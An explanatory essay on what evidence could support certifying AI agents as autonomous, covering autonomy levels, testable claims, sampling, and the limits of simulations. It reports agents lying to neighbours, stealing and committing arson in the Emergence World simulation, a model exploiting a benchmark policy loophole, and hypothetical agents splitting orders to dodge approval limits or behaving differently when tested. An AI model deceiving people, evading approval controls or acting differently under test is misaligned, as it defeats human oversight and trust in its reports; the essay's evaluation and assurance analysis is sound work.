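# The evidence needed to certify general autonomy in AI agents

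## Agents, autonomy and what a certificate states

An AI agent is a software system, built on one or more AI models, that takes actions in an environment, such as running code, filling in web forms, sending messages or placing orders. Unlike a simple chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent works through a task, often over many steps. Its owner gains most when nobody has to supervise it, so developers like to claim, and buyers like to hear, that people can leave the agent to work alone, perhaps on many kinds of work. A certificate is a third party's formal statement that a named system meets stated requirements. Whether anyone could honestly certify so broad a claim depends on the evidence.

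*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's Claude models, mentions systems of several agents that operate for hours. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the 99.9th percentile for uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The median was about 45 seconds, so long unattended runs were still rare in that product. Certificates for agents are nevertheless already on sale. In February 2026, the audit firm Schellman (2026) announced that it would collect evidence for certificates under AIUC-1, a standard for agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). In March, *UiPath secures landmark AIUC-1 certification for AI agents* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the automation vendor UiPath held one.

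### Model, harness and agent

The model is the trained part of an agent. It takes in text or images and produces text, which may include a request to use a tool, but it cannot carry out that request itself. The software around it, called the harness, supplies tools, memory and instructions, passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the model and harness together. The same model in two different harnesses is therefore two different agents, and a result for one cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

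The vocabulary is unsettled. Anthropic also calls the harness a "scaffold", and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) opens with a practitioner asking what the two words mean. An evaluation harness is separate equipment that testers use to hand out tasks, record every step and grade the outcome. "Agent" has no agreed definition either. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as any compound software system that contains at least one AI model and acts within an environment. Anthropic defines it as any AI system with tools that let it act. The two definitions agree on most commercial products.

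Suppose a company uses an agent to place its purchase orders. The model reads stock levels and price lists. The harness connects it to the purchasing system and the suppliers' websites, keeps a memory of past orders and holds the company's written purchasing policy. If the company replaces the model, adds a tool or rewrites the policy, it has a different agent, even though the name stays the same.

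### Autonomy, agency and capability

Feng and colleagues distinguish "autonomy" from "agency", terms that writers on agents have often used interchangeably. Certifiers need the same distinction, and they can't assume that either property simply grows with capability.

Capability is what an agent can do at its best, whether or not anyone lets it act alone. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Feng and colleagues use "intention" loosely, for any impetus to act, to avoid settling whether software can truly intend something. In practice, agency means what the agent can act on through its tools and permissions. Autonomy is the extent to which the agent operates without its user's involvement.

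In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator runs continuously in the background of an application, working through large volumes of sums unsupervised. It has high autonomy and low agency. Another agent has many tools but stops regularly to ask its user for feedback, so it has more agency and less autonomy. A manager can change the purchasing agent's agency, autonomy and capability separately. Withdrawing its access to suppliers' websites lowers its agency, requiring a buyer's signature on every order lowers its autonomy, and switching to a weaker model lowers its capability.

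Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make independently of how capable the agent is. Anthropic partly disagrees, arguing that autonomy emerges in deployment from the model's behaviour, the product's design and how users choose to supervise, and is not a fixed property of a model or system. Usage data from Claude Code support Anthropic's view. The product asks for approval of each action by default, yet people with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. The same product therefore ran at quite different degrees of autonomy depending on the user. These data come from a single company's programming tool and may not carry over to purchasing or medicine. Still, an issuer who examines only the design will learn the range of autonomy available to users, but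 not the level they choose.

### Five levels, by what the user does

Feng and colleagues propose a scale with five levels, each named for the role left to the user. They illustrate it with one research request, holding the model, tools and environment fixed so that only the user's role changes. The same exercise works for a smaller job, reordering packing tape with the purchasing agent.

| Level | The user's role | How the tape gets ordered |
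|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The buyer compares suppliers and fills in the order; the agent looks up last year's price when asked. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts the order while the buyer phones a supplier; the buyer edits the draft and can take over at any moment. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and runs the purchase, and asks the buyer along the way whether price or delivery date matters more. |
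| 4 | Approver | The agent picks supplier and quantity by itself; the buyer only approves the final order. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent orders the tape; the buyer can read the log or press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else. |

A higher level does not mean a better agent. A very capable agent can operate at level 2 because its owner wants people to keep their skills, and a mediocre one can operate at level 5 if the task is simple enough. The level by itself does not measure risk either. Feng and colleagues note that a level 5 agent that can earn revenue on its own poses similar risks to a level 4 agent that can do so once a user clicks "approve". They leave open how to keep users from rubber-stamping these requests. If a buyer approves four hundred orders a week without reading them, the agent is nominally at level 4 but in practice operates close to level 5.

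Feng and colleagues use "user" to mean whoever issues the initial request, which may be another AI agent. An agent could therefore consult its user at every step without any human being involved. A certificate meant to reassure people about human control should specify that the user is a person.

The scale does not measure breadth. The purchasing agent could operate at level 5 while ordering only packing tape. General autonomy means autonomy over a wide and partly unforeseen range of tasks, which is a far larger claim than a high level on one listed job. Feng and colleagues suggest that outside bodies issue "autonomy certificates" that cap the level at which an agent may operate. They also suggest that testers find the level by having a standby user help only on request. But a cap on the level in a specified environment does not show that the agent can handle whatever tasks arise.

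### Tests, audits, declarations and certificates

The terms for checking a product against requirements are older than today's agents. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), defines them for goods, services, processes, people and organizations. Its definitions all start from a specified requirement, which is a stated need or expectation. In the purchasing agent example, the requirement is that the agent never places an order above €5,000 without a buyer's approval.

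A test determines a characteristic of an object by a set procedure. Testers might send the agent two hundred requests above the limit and count the orders that go through without approval. The result is a number and does not include a judgment of whether the agent is fit for use.

In an audit, auditors gather relevant information and evaluate it objectively to determine how far the agent meets the requirement. They might read the test procedure, inspect the permission settings and search the order history for large orders split in two. The ISO/IEC definition allows a company to audit itself. For claims about agents, the useful definition is narrower and requires someone other than the party making the claims to examine them and the evidence.

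The evidence leads to a decision, which may be followed by a statement that the object meets the requirement. The statement is called a declaration if the developer makes it, and a certification if it comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product. In ISO/IEC terms, a consultant who acts on the developer's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work, so hiring one does not turn a declaration into a certification. A large customer may also run its own checks before buying, but the vocabulary has no special word for the resulting statement.

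Accreditation formally recognises that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific kind of assessment. The accreditor does not test the agent again. How much assurance accreditation gives depends on who the accreditor is, since ISO/IEC accepts that an accreditor's authority may come from government, contracts, market acceptance or the owner of the certification scheme. For instance, the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) names AIUC as the body that accredited it to audit against AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard.

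A certificate's scope is the range of objects or characteristics it covers, and a reader should check it first. In the agent industry, "certified" can describe a person, an organization or an agent. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) certifies builders who understand MCP, a protocol for agent tools. ISO 42001, an AI management standard, applies to an organization's governance. AIUC-1 applies to individual agents and agent systems. A vendor could truthfully advertise either of the first two even if no one had tested its agent.

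After issuing a certificate, the issuer can repeat its checks to keep the statement valid (surveillance), restrict the statement temporarily (suspension) or revoke it (withdrawal). ISO/IEC adds that the assurance is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

Verification confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, while validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An assessor can verify the claim that an agent placed 1,900 of 2,000 orders correctly in March, but can at most validate the claim that it can run purchasing on its own. A claim of general autonomy is also about future use, and it covers tasks that nobody has yet listed.

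### The kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence can be relevant to such a claim, and they differ mainly in how close they are to real use and who controls them.

1. In a demonstration, the developer shows the agent completing a task. The audience learns that the agent can succeed at least once, on an occasion that the developer picked.
2. A simulation imitates the environment, the users or the consequences. The purchasing agent might order from made-up suppliers in a copy of the company's system, with a second AI model playing the buyer.
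3. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring, which lets different teams compare different agents. Many benchmarks run in simulated environments.
4. In a trial on real work, the agent places real orders with real money for a limited period, under a plan that the evaluators wrote beforehand.
5. The operating record is what accumulates in ordinary use: logs, errors, complaints, and every intervention, meaning any help, correction or approval that a person gave the agent during a task.
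6. In an audit, an outside party examines the other evidence and checks whether it supports the claim.

A simulation result is best treated as a hypothesis about what the agent will do in use. The later items on the list can test that hypothesis, though each has limits. With any kind of evidence, evaluators have to check the outcome rather than rely on the agent's account of its work. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

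Evidence of this kind can lack construct validity, external validity or reproducibility. A test has construct validity if it measures the property its makers claim it measures. Anthropic reports that on τ2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and failed the task as written, though in Anthropic's view it had found the customer a better solution. The score measured whether the model gave the expected answer, so anyone who took it for a measure of good service would have been misled. A result has external validity if it holds outside the conditions of the test. The purchasing agent may do very well with made-up suppliers who answer promptly and in full, but do worse with real ones who don't. A result is reproducible if another party, given the same materials, gets the same result within the stated error. The definition allows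 for error because an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. The materials have to include the harness, since a second laboratory that builds its own has tested a different agent.

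## Turning "generally autonomous" into a claim that can be tested

Suppose the developer of the purchasing agent advertises, "Our agent is generally autonomous and handles procurement end to end with 99% accuracy." Nobody could test that claim, because it leaves out which version the developer ran, which orders it tried, what it counted as accurate, and how often a person stepped in. The phrase "generally autonomous" also has no fixed meaning. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that autonomy is part of every definition of an AI agent, but that the field has no standard way to measure how much autonomy an agent has.

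In this invented example, the developer holds the narrower belief that the agent places orders of up to $5,000 without a buyer's approval, completes 99% of them correctly without help, and places at most one harmful order in 1,000. A real developer could believe something similar, and testers could check whether it was true.

### Capability, ceiling and fitness

People who call an agent autonomous may be making any of three claims. A capability claim is that the agent can do the work alone. A ceiling claim is that it acts alone up to a stated level and no further. A fitness claim is that its owner can safely leave it unsupervised.

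Capability is the easiest to show. To show that an agent can place orders, for example, evaluators can watch it place thirty unaided and then check that all thirty appear in the suppliers' systems.

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates based on ceiling claims. A developer would give the certifier a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent operates at a given level and no higher. The certifier would then run private tests. The purchasing agent's ceiling is its $5,000 approval limit. Ten thousand correct small orders would be no evidence that it stays within the limit. The claim would be refuted if the agent placed one unapproved order for $5,001. The best support for the claim is a control outside the agent, such as a purchasing system that rejects orders above the limit without a buyer's signature.

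A fitness claim covers how often the agent gets the work right and what happens when it doesn't. A company relies on this claim when it moves the buyer to other work. The claim may also affect who pays for mistakes. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability, proposes that responsibility shift from users to developers as users lose control. It mentions incorrect purchases among the more tangible harms agents can cause.

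An agent can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. The purchasing agent might be able to place orders and might stay under its ceiling for a year, but still send one order in fifty to the wrong warehouse.

### Upper and lower bounds

To rule out a dangerous ability, evaluators need an upper bound on performance. Suppose the company worries that the agent could get round its limit by splitting an $8,000 order in two. If testers see it do so in 3 runs out of 100, they know that it can. If they never see it, the agent may still be able to do it, because clearer instructions, more attempts or a better tool might have brought the behaviour out. Careless testing makes the agent look safer than it is, so testers have to put real work into elicitation, which means bringing out the best performance an agent is capable of, before they can conclude that it rarely or never succeeds.

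Licensing an agent for unattended use requires a lower bound on its reliability. Testers should run the agent as customers will get it, with ordinary instructions and one attempt per order. A success on the fifth attempt counts as a failure here, although it would be good evidence of a dangerous ability. Clumsy instructions make the agent look less reliable than it is, which disadvantages the developer.

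Let *p* be the true share of orders that the agent completes correctly without help, and *h* the true share in which it does harm. The developer claims that *p* ≥ 0.99 and *h* ≤ 0.001. Testers can only estimate these rates from a sample, so they calculate a lower confidence limit for *p* and an upper confidence limit for *h*. The evidence supports the claim only if the lower limit is at least 0.99 and the upper limit is at most 0.001. An observed success rate of exactly 99% is not enough, because the true rate could easily be lower.

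The burden of proof should also grow with the agent's autonomy. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher autonomy level. The paper presents this rule as a design requirement rather than a theorem, so certifiers still have to decide how large each increase should be.

### The fields of a testable claim

| Field | What the developer writes down | What can go wrong without it |
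|---|---|---|
| System version and harness | Model, tools, instructions, permissions, memory | The developer swaps the model and keeps the claim |
| User involvement | What people do while the agent works | Quiet corrections count as unaided successes |
| Operating domain | Tasks, tools, permissions and conditions | A result for routine reorders passes for all purchasing |
| Success threshold | What a correct result is, and the required share | The agent's own "done" counts as success |
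| Harm threshold | What harm is, and the tolerated rate | A late parcel and a fraudulent payment count alike |
| Budget | Attempts, time and money per task | Testers buy success with retries |
| Duration | Length of unattended running, and expiry date | A one-day trial stands in for a year of use |

A single level doesn't fully describe user involvement. Interface divides control into who decides when the agent acts and who decides how it does the task. The purchasing agent decides how to do the task, but starts only when an employee makes a request. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it operates at level 5 for purchases up to $5,000 and at level 4 for larger ones, which a buyer must approve. Testers also have to decide how to count requests that the agent hands back. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests, hands back 200 and completes 792 of the other 800 correctly. Its score is 99% if testers exclude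 the returned requests and 79.2% if they include them in the total. Excluding them lets a developer raise the score by having the agent hand back every difficult request.

The operational envelope described in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* is a usable way to specify the operating domain. It sets out the actions the agent may take, the subject areas it may reason about, the conditions that must always hold and the regulations that apply. A run complies only if every step stays within all four, so a run with a correct final result still doesn't comply if it included a forbidden step.

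To judge whether the harm threshold is acceptable, a company has to multiply it by its order volume. At 400 orders a week, one harmful order in 1,000 comes to about 21 a year. If each lost the full $5,000, the company would lose roughly $100,000 a year. Some companies would accept that as cheaper than a buyer's salary, and others wouldn't.

Duration matters for a similar reason. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how far apart checks on an agent may be. If each order has at least probability *p* of being right, given that all earlier ones were, the chance of getting *L* orders in a row right is at least *p*ᴸ. An owner who wants a guaranteed chance of at least τ can therefore let the agent handle at most ln τ / ln *p* orders between checks, rounded down. With *p* = 0.99 and τ = 0.5, that is 68 orders. If the agent handles 80 orders a day, its guaranteed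 chance of completing a day without an error is below 50%.

With the fields filled in, the developer's claim might read:

> Version 3.2 of the purchasing agent orders office and packaging supplies from 140 approved suppliers when an employee requests them. The annex lists its model, tools, instructions, permissions and starting memory. It places orders of up to $5,000 without human involvement and sends larger ones to a human buyer, treating same-day orders to one supplier as a single order. On requests of up to $5,000, in the mix the company received over the past twelve months, it completes at least 99% correctly without help, and at most one order in 1,000 is harmful. Each limit holds with 95% confidence. An order is correct if the supplier confirms the right goods, quantity, price and address. It is harmful if it costs the company more than $500 that it cannot recover, breaks the law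 or discloses confidential data. Requests the agent hands back count as not completed. Each request gets one attempt, 30 minutes and $2 of computing. A buyer reads the log every five working days, and the memory then returns to its starting state. The claim lapses after six months, or as soon as anyone changes an item in the annex.

This is far less exciting than the advertisement, and it could turn out to be false, which is the point of writing it.

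### What "general" requires

To restore the word "general" to the rewritten claim, the developer would have to define a population of tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* distinguishes an agent that performs all tasks in certain circumstances, with a person overseeing the rest, from one that performs all tasks with no oversight. Testers can sample from the circumstances if the developer lists them, but they can't sample from "all tasks" because it doesn't specify which tasks are included.

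*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) formally defines generality as a relation between an agent, a set of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a performance measure and a resource budget. Under this definition, a claim of general intelligence that leaves out the distribution is undefined rather than false.

Whether an agent passes can depend on the distribution of orders at the company using it. Suppose the purchasing agent gets 99.5% of orders from familiar suppliers right, but only 90% of orders from new ones. If new suppliers account for 2% of orders, it succeeds 99.3% of the time overall and meets its threshold. If they account for 10%, it succeeds 98.55% of the time and misses the threshold.

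For a general claim, the population consists of task families, which are groups of similar tasks on which an agent tends to succeed or fail together. A developer claiming general autonomy in office administration might list purchasing, travel booking, expense claims, scheduling and forty more. Evaluators have to fix the list before testing, because the way tasks are grouped affects the score. An agent that passes three families out of four scores 75%. If evaluators split one of those three into five smaller families, and the agent passes all five, the same agent scores seven out of eight, or 87.5%.

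Evaluators then need a rule for drawing families, and tasks within them. If they draw in proportion to real use, the owner learns what failure rate to expect. If they give each family an equal chance, rare work such as a product recall counts as much as daily work. Either rule is reasonable if they choose it before seeing any results. An agent can still score well on average while failing completely in one family, so Majumdar also defines a stricter measure, the performance an agent reaches on all but a small stated share of tasks.

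Evaluators can approximate unforeseen tasks by keeping some task families secret from the developer and reporting the results on them separately. Success on these families is evidence about the population they were drawn from, but weak evidence about anything else.

### Three ways to assign a level or score

Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's autonomy level by assisted evaluation. Testers set a pass mark, *T*, and run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches *T* on all the main tasks, it is at level 5. If not, they run it again with a standby user who approves or rejects its actions (level 4), then with one who also gives advice (level 3), and so on until it reaches *T*. Testers determine the level from records of what the user did. A level 1 result takes five rounds, so testers may start at the level they expect.

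A purchasing agent that completes 96% of orders correctly by itself is at level 5 if *T* is 95%, but at level 4 or lower if *T* is 99%. A better model could raise the agent's level without any change to how the developer wants people to supervise it. The level therefore depends on capability, which Feng and colleagues want evaluators to measure separately.

The method can also assign two agents the same level for opposite reasons. An agent whose developer requires approval for every order will stall in the first round and pass in the second. An agent that acts freely but often picks the wrong supplier will also fail the first round, and may pass the second once a buyer can reject its mistakes. Both end up at level 4, but only the first is limited to that level, because the second can place bad orders without approval. Assisted evaluation measures how much help an agent needs to reach *T*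 on given tasks, which is useful evidence of capability. For a fitness claim, testers would also have to count harmful orders, and they should reset the agent's memory between rounds so that they don't mistake the effect of practice for the effect of help.

Code inspection comes closer to the ceiling. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, without running them. Three raters read the code and placed each application in a lower, middle or higher autonomy band on five attributes: the actions it can take, its environment, how its agents interact, how it involves people and how well people can observe it. Some scores follow from a single setting, such as the one that makes an agent consult a person always, only about when to stop, or never. Seven of the ten applications were in the higher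 band for human involvement, meaning they involved people least, and eight were in the higher band for actions.

The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Kappa was lower for observability (0.47) and actions (0.30). Kappa tends to fall when most items are rated in the same band, which may explain part of the low figure for actions. Even so, a certifier would want better agreement on what an agent can do.

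Someone inspecting the purchasing agent's code could find the rule that sends orders above $5,000 to a buyer and check whether the agent can alter it. This takes little effort and gives strong evidence for the ceiling, but it doesn't show whether the agent splits orders to stay under it, or how many orders the agent gets right. Cihon and colleagues add that an application may keep a person in conversation with one agent while others run beneath it without human input. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary step, but say it misses how the user and agent interact.

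Composite indices combine several measures into a single number. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, ranks systems from AAI-0 (fixed office scripts) to AAI-4 (full artificial general intelligence) and beyond. The score is a weighted geometric mean of ten axes, including autonomy, generality, planning, memory and economic throughput. Chojecki carefully specifies the task families, scoring rules, thresholds, sampling and costs, but illustrates the scale with synthetic experiments.

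Oddly, the autonomy axis can give an agent a higher score for taking more steps to do the same task. For each task, testers count the actions the agent takes without interruption, divide by a cap and treat any result above 1 as 1. They then average the results and rescale them. With a cap of 50, an agent that needs 40 clicks to place an order gets 0.8 before rescaling and one that needs 8 gets 0.16, whether or not the order is right. Chojecki also advises testers to report the share of tasks completed without intervention, and a buyer would learn more from that figure. The generality axis, the share of task families in which the agent's average quality reaches a threshold, is also useful by itself.

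Combining the axes into one score loses information. With two equally weighted axes, scores of 0.9 and 0.4 have the same geometric mean, 0.6, as two scores of 0.6. A zero on any weighted axis would make the whole product zero, which is a problem for purchasing software because one of the axes is embodiment. The index also has no separate axis for harm. A certifier could not derive the purchasing agent's ceiling or its rate of harmful orders from the index.

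### The objection that nobody can verify autonomy

Some theorists argue that no test could establish autonomy, however well the developer words the claim. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) defines an autonomous agent as one that keeps its own internal states, generates actions from its own logic, and reads from and writes to its environment. Azadi argues that such an agent, if it can pursue arbitrary goals, can imitate any computer program. Azadi concludes that "autonomy implies undecidability", because deciding whether the agent will ever reach a certain state includes deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do in every case (the halting problem).

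The conclusion is that at least one question about the agent has no general method of solution. Testers can still answer some other questions. For example, they can run the purchasing agent's next 1,000 requests to find out whether it overspends on them. Azadi also concedes that the framework often assumes unlimited computing resources, denies that AI systems can have genuine autonomy, and recommends external controls and rigorous verification for them.

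Majumdar's version is harder to dismiss, because it applies even when the tasks, distribution, measure and budget are fixed. It uses Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. So no algorithm can read any agent's description and always judge correctly whether the agent is general. Li and colleagues prove a similar limit for keeping to a goal over an unbounded future. But a certifier has a narrower task than judging all possible agents forever. It observes one agent and issues a statement that covers six months and gives the chance of error.

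Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses the argument to challenge testing itself, because a perfect score is logically compatible with an unsafe system. The paper describes a hypothetical system that behaves properly on every case in the test set and badly on every case outside it. Whenever testers add a case, the system changes to pass that one too, so it scores 100% at every stage but is never safe. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that such a system is unlikely to arise by accident.

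The construction needs a system whose behaviour fits the test set in advance, so it no longer works if testers freeze the agent before drawing cases at random from the population. An agent that fails on a share ε of the population passes all *n* independent draws with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks as *n* grows. Majumdar uses the same expression to argue that no finite sample can settle generality for every distribution of tasks. That argument applies when someone claims success on every distribution, or when the true failure rate is too close to the threshold for the sample to tell them apart. The purchasing claim names one distribution, and an agent whose failure rate is too close to the threshold doesn't get a certificate. Random sampling cannot exclude very rare failures, so the claim allows a rate of harm instead of promising none. Random sampling also doesn't help if the agent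 can recognise a test and behave differently in use.

One of Li and colleagues' results does apply to bounded claims. If two runs leave identical records but only one kept to the goal, nobody can tell from the record which one did, and adding more monitors that read the same record won't help. For example, the purchasing agent's log may show the same confirmed order whether the supplier is genuine or a fraudster with a convincing website, so testers have to call the supplier or look in the warehouse.

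Gumbau Mezquita accepts that someone could verify one fixed system at one instant, but no algorithm can, in general, extend that verdict to whatever the system becomes next. This is a good reason to state the version in the claim and to account for the agent's memory, since an agent that learns from each order changes slightly over the week. The weekly reset in the purchasing claim limits these changes to a period that testers can reproduce. If the developer installs a new model, a buyer can go back to approving every order until the testers have drawn and run a fresh sample.

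## What simulation results can and cannot support

Simulation is the cheapest way to draw a fresh sample. Testers could run the new version of the purchasing agent through ten thousand invented orders overnight, without spending money or contacting a supplier. If it got 99.2% of them right, that figure would measure its accuracy in the simulator. The agent could still do worse at the company, even if the testers did everything correctly.

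Running more simulated orders gives a better estimate of an agent's success rate in the simulator, but no information about the gap between that rate and its success rate in use. With 10,000 runs and a simulated success rate of 78%, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points. When researchers replaced simulated customers with people in one benchmark, the success rate fell by as much as 14 points. Only observations of real use can measure this gap, and without them a simulated success rate is a hypothesis about how the agent will perform in use. A trial on real orders leaves a gap too, because next month's orders will differ from this month's, but its conditions are much closer to real use.

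### What a simulator replaces

Testers can simulate an agent's environment, its users, the consequences of its actions and the other agents it deals with. Each substitution adds an assumption that the result depends on.

| What testers imitate | In the purchasing simulator | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A copy of the purchasing system, with invented stock | The real system has the same delays, error messages and out-of-date prices |
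| Users | An AI model that writes employees' requests | Employees are as clear and as patient as the model |
| Other agents | A second model that plays the suppliers' sales agents | Real sales agents bargain and make mistakes in similar ways |
| Consequences | No money leaves and no goods arrive | Nothing that follows an order would change later orders |

Testers can easily overlook the assumption that the simulator reproduces the consequences of the agent's actions. At a real company, an employee complains about a wrong delivery, the agent stores the complaint in its memory, and this changes the following week's orders. A simulator that ends each run at the order confirmation leaves all of this out. Relying on the result also means assuming that the agent doesn't recognise the test.

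If each of the four assumptions had an independent 90% chance of being close enough to the truth, there would be only a 66% chance that all four were.

### Theft and arson in Emergence World

A widely reported 2026 experiment replaced all four at once. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated town built by their employer, Emergence AI, which sells agent systems to businesses. Ten agents live there for 15 days, with more than 40 places to visit and over 120 tools. Each agent has a role, such as scientist or conflict mediator, and remembers events and relationships. Agents constantly lose energy and die if it runs out. Recharging costs credits, which they earn by persuading the others to vote them a grant. They can pass laws with 70% of the vote. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but some tools let agents punch, steal and set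 fire to buildings.

The researchers ran five of these worlds. In four, all ten agents ran on the same model, a different one in each world, and in the fifth the agents ran on a mixture of those four models. Roles, rules, tools and starting conditions were the same in all five. The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's first report, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and cover successful punches, thefts and arsons. The other figures come from the paper.

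| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |

The Grok world ended after about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules, but they neglected to keep themselves alive and all died within a week. The Claude world had no crime but the most confirmed deception. In a typical lie, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits left and was about to shut down, when the town's ledger showed that it had some. The researchers checked each suspected lie against such records. This check was needed because the AI model they used to find lies had also flagged true complaints about real thefts.

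How much this shows depends on the number of independent runs. The researchers say they ran each configuration several times and saw the same broad outcome each time, but they don't say how many times, and they publish figures from only one representative run per world. The ten agents in a world don't count as ten independent observations, because they share a history. In the Grok world, one agent punched another within hours, the victim hit back, and by the end of the first day five agents had broken the rules. If the first evening had gone differently, the rest of the fortnight might have too. The published data therefore provide one observation per world, which isn't enough to calculate how much two worlds running on the same model would differ.

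The reported counts are also inconsistent. The first report gives 352 crimes for the mixed world, while the paper gives 237. The paper's table lists 28 arsons for one agent, Flora, but its appendix lists 56.

The simulation's instructions also limit what its results can support. The prompt tells the conflict mediator to "manufacture productive conflict", including by physical confrontation. It tells every agent that punching and intimidating others will restore its influence, but also that violence is criminal. The description of the arson tool reserves it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". These instructions read like those of a role-playing game, and a model that sets fire to the library may just be playing a role. Every world had the same instructions, so they can't by themselves explain why the models behaved differently. But they make it hard to predict from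 the town how the same models would behave in a purchasing department, where nobody writes instructions like these.

The design supports some conclusions well. In this town, with these instructions, behaviour differed greatly between models. Agents sometimes break a written rule when they have a tool for breaking it. Agents in a population with no recorded crime can still lie. One well-documented run is enough to support the last two conclusions, because they claim only that something can happen.

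Ranking the models would take many more runs, and the ranking would cover only the inexpensive models used here. Showing that agents pick up bad habits from each other would also take many more runs. Emergence AI reported that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, adopted intimidation and theft in the mixed world. According to the paper, this refers to three acts out of 8,168, all by one agent, Kade. After Flora had burned down Kade's home twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. These acts are as consistent with retaliation as with Kade learning new norms from its neighbours, and the Claude-only world had no arsonist to retaliate against.

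The researchers also report that Grok agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own world and 0.4% in the mixed one, perhaps because calmer neighbours restrained them. But Grok filled all ten roles in its own world and only three in the mixed one, where Gemini played the conflict mediator. To separate the effects of model, role and neighbours, a team would have to run many mixed worlds and rotate the roles among the models. The researchers have released their prompts, configuration and logs, so another team could do this.

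Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about model rankings and describe their wider observations as illustrations. Public statements about the experiment went further. Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive and a co-author of the paper, told Tech Monitor that "no amount of model-level guardrails" would stop such systems becoming unpredictable, and recommended a separate safety layer based on formal verification. The experiment did not compare towns with and without such a layer, though a control outside the model may well be a good idea. Euronews (2026) reported that rule-breaking and even collapse can emerge rapidly when agents run simulated societies without human oversight. An entry in the AI incidents and hazards monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026),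 links the events to the risks of real deployment. These claims may all be right, and the simulation is a reason to investigate them, but it includes no observations of agents doing real work.

### Simulated users compared with people

Researchers have directly measured the gap between simulated and real users with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline or a shop while a second AI model plays the customer. Software then checks whether the database ended up in the right state. Because the customer is a separate component, researchers can replace the second model with a person and keep everything else the same.

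Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. Differences in the conversations may explain the gap. People sent short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, and people in about 15%. Simulated customers also tended to volunteer their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they often tried a different approach instead of complaining.

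A simulated customer may also be unable to give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench's simulated customer ends the conversation only once its goal is met. An employee who gets annoyed with the purchasing agent can phone the supplier instead, but a simulator built this way would never record that the agent had lost a user.

Simulated users can understate an agent's success rate as well as overstate it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) selected 18 shop tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. An agent working with simulated users had succeeded at these levels 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time, which averages 50% by construction. With participants in the United States, the agent averaged 45.2%. The gap was only about five points because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. With these participants,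 the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks that always failed in simulation, but only 39% of the time on the 60% tasks. Measured level by level, the average error was 15.1 points.

Some of that is probably luck. The researchers assigned the levels from only five simulated runs per task, and a task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time. It would then be placed in the hardest group, and its success rate would seem to improve when people tried it. Luck can't easily explain the differences between groups of people, though. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation's average error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A company whose employees write in several dialects, or in a second language, should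 expect the gap between simulated and real results to vary among them.

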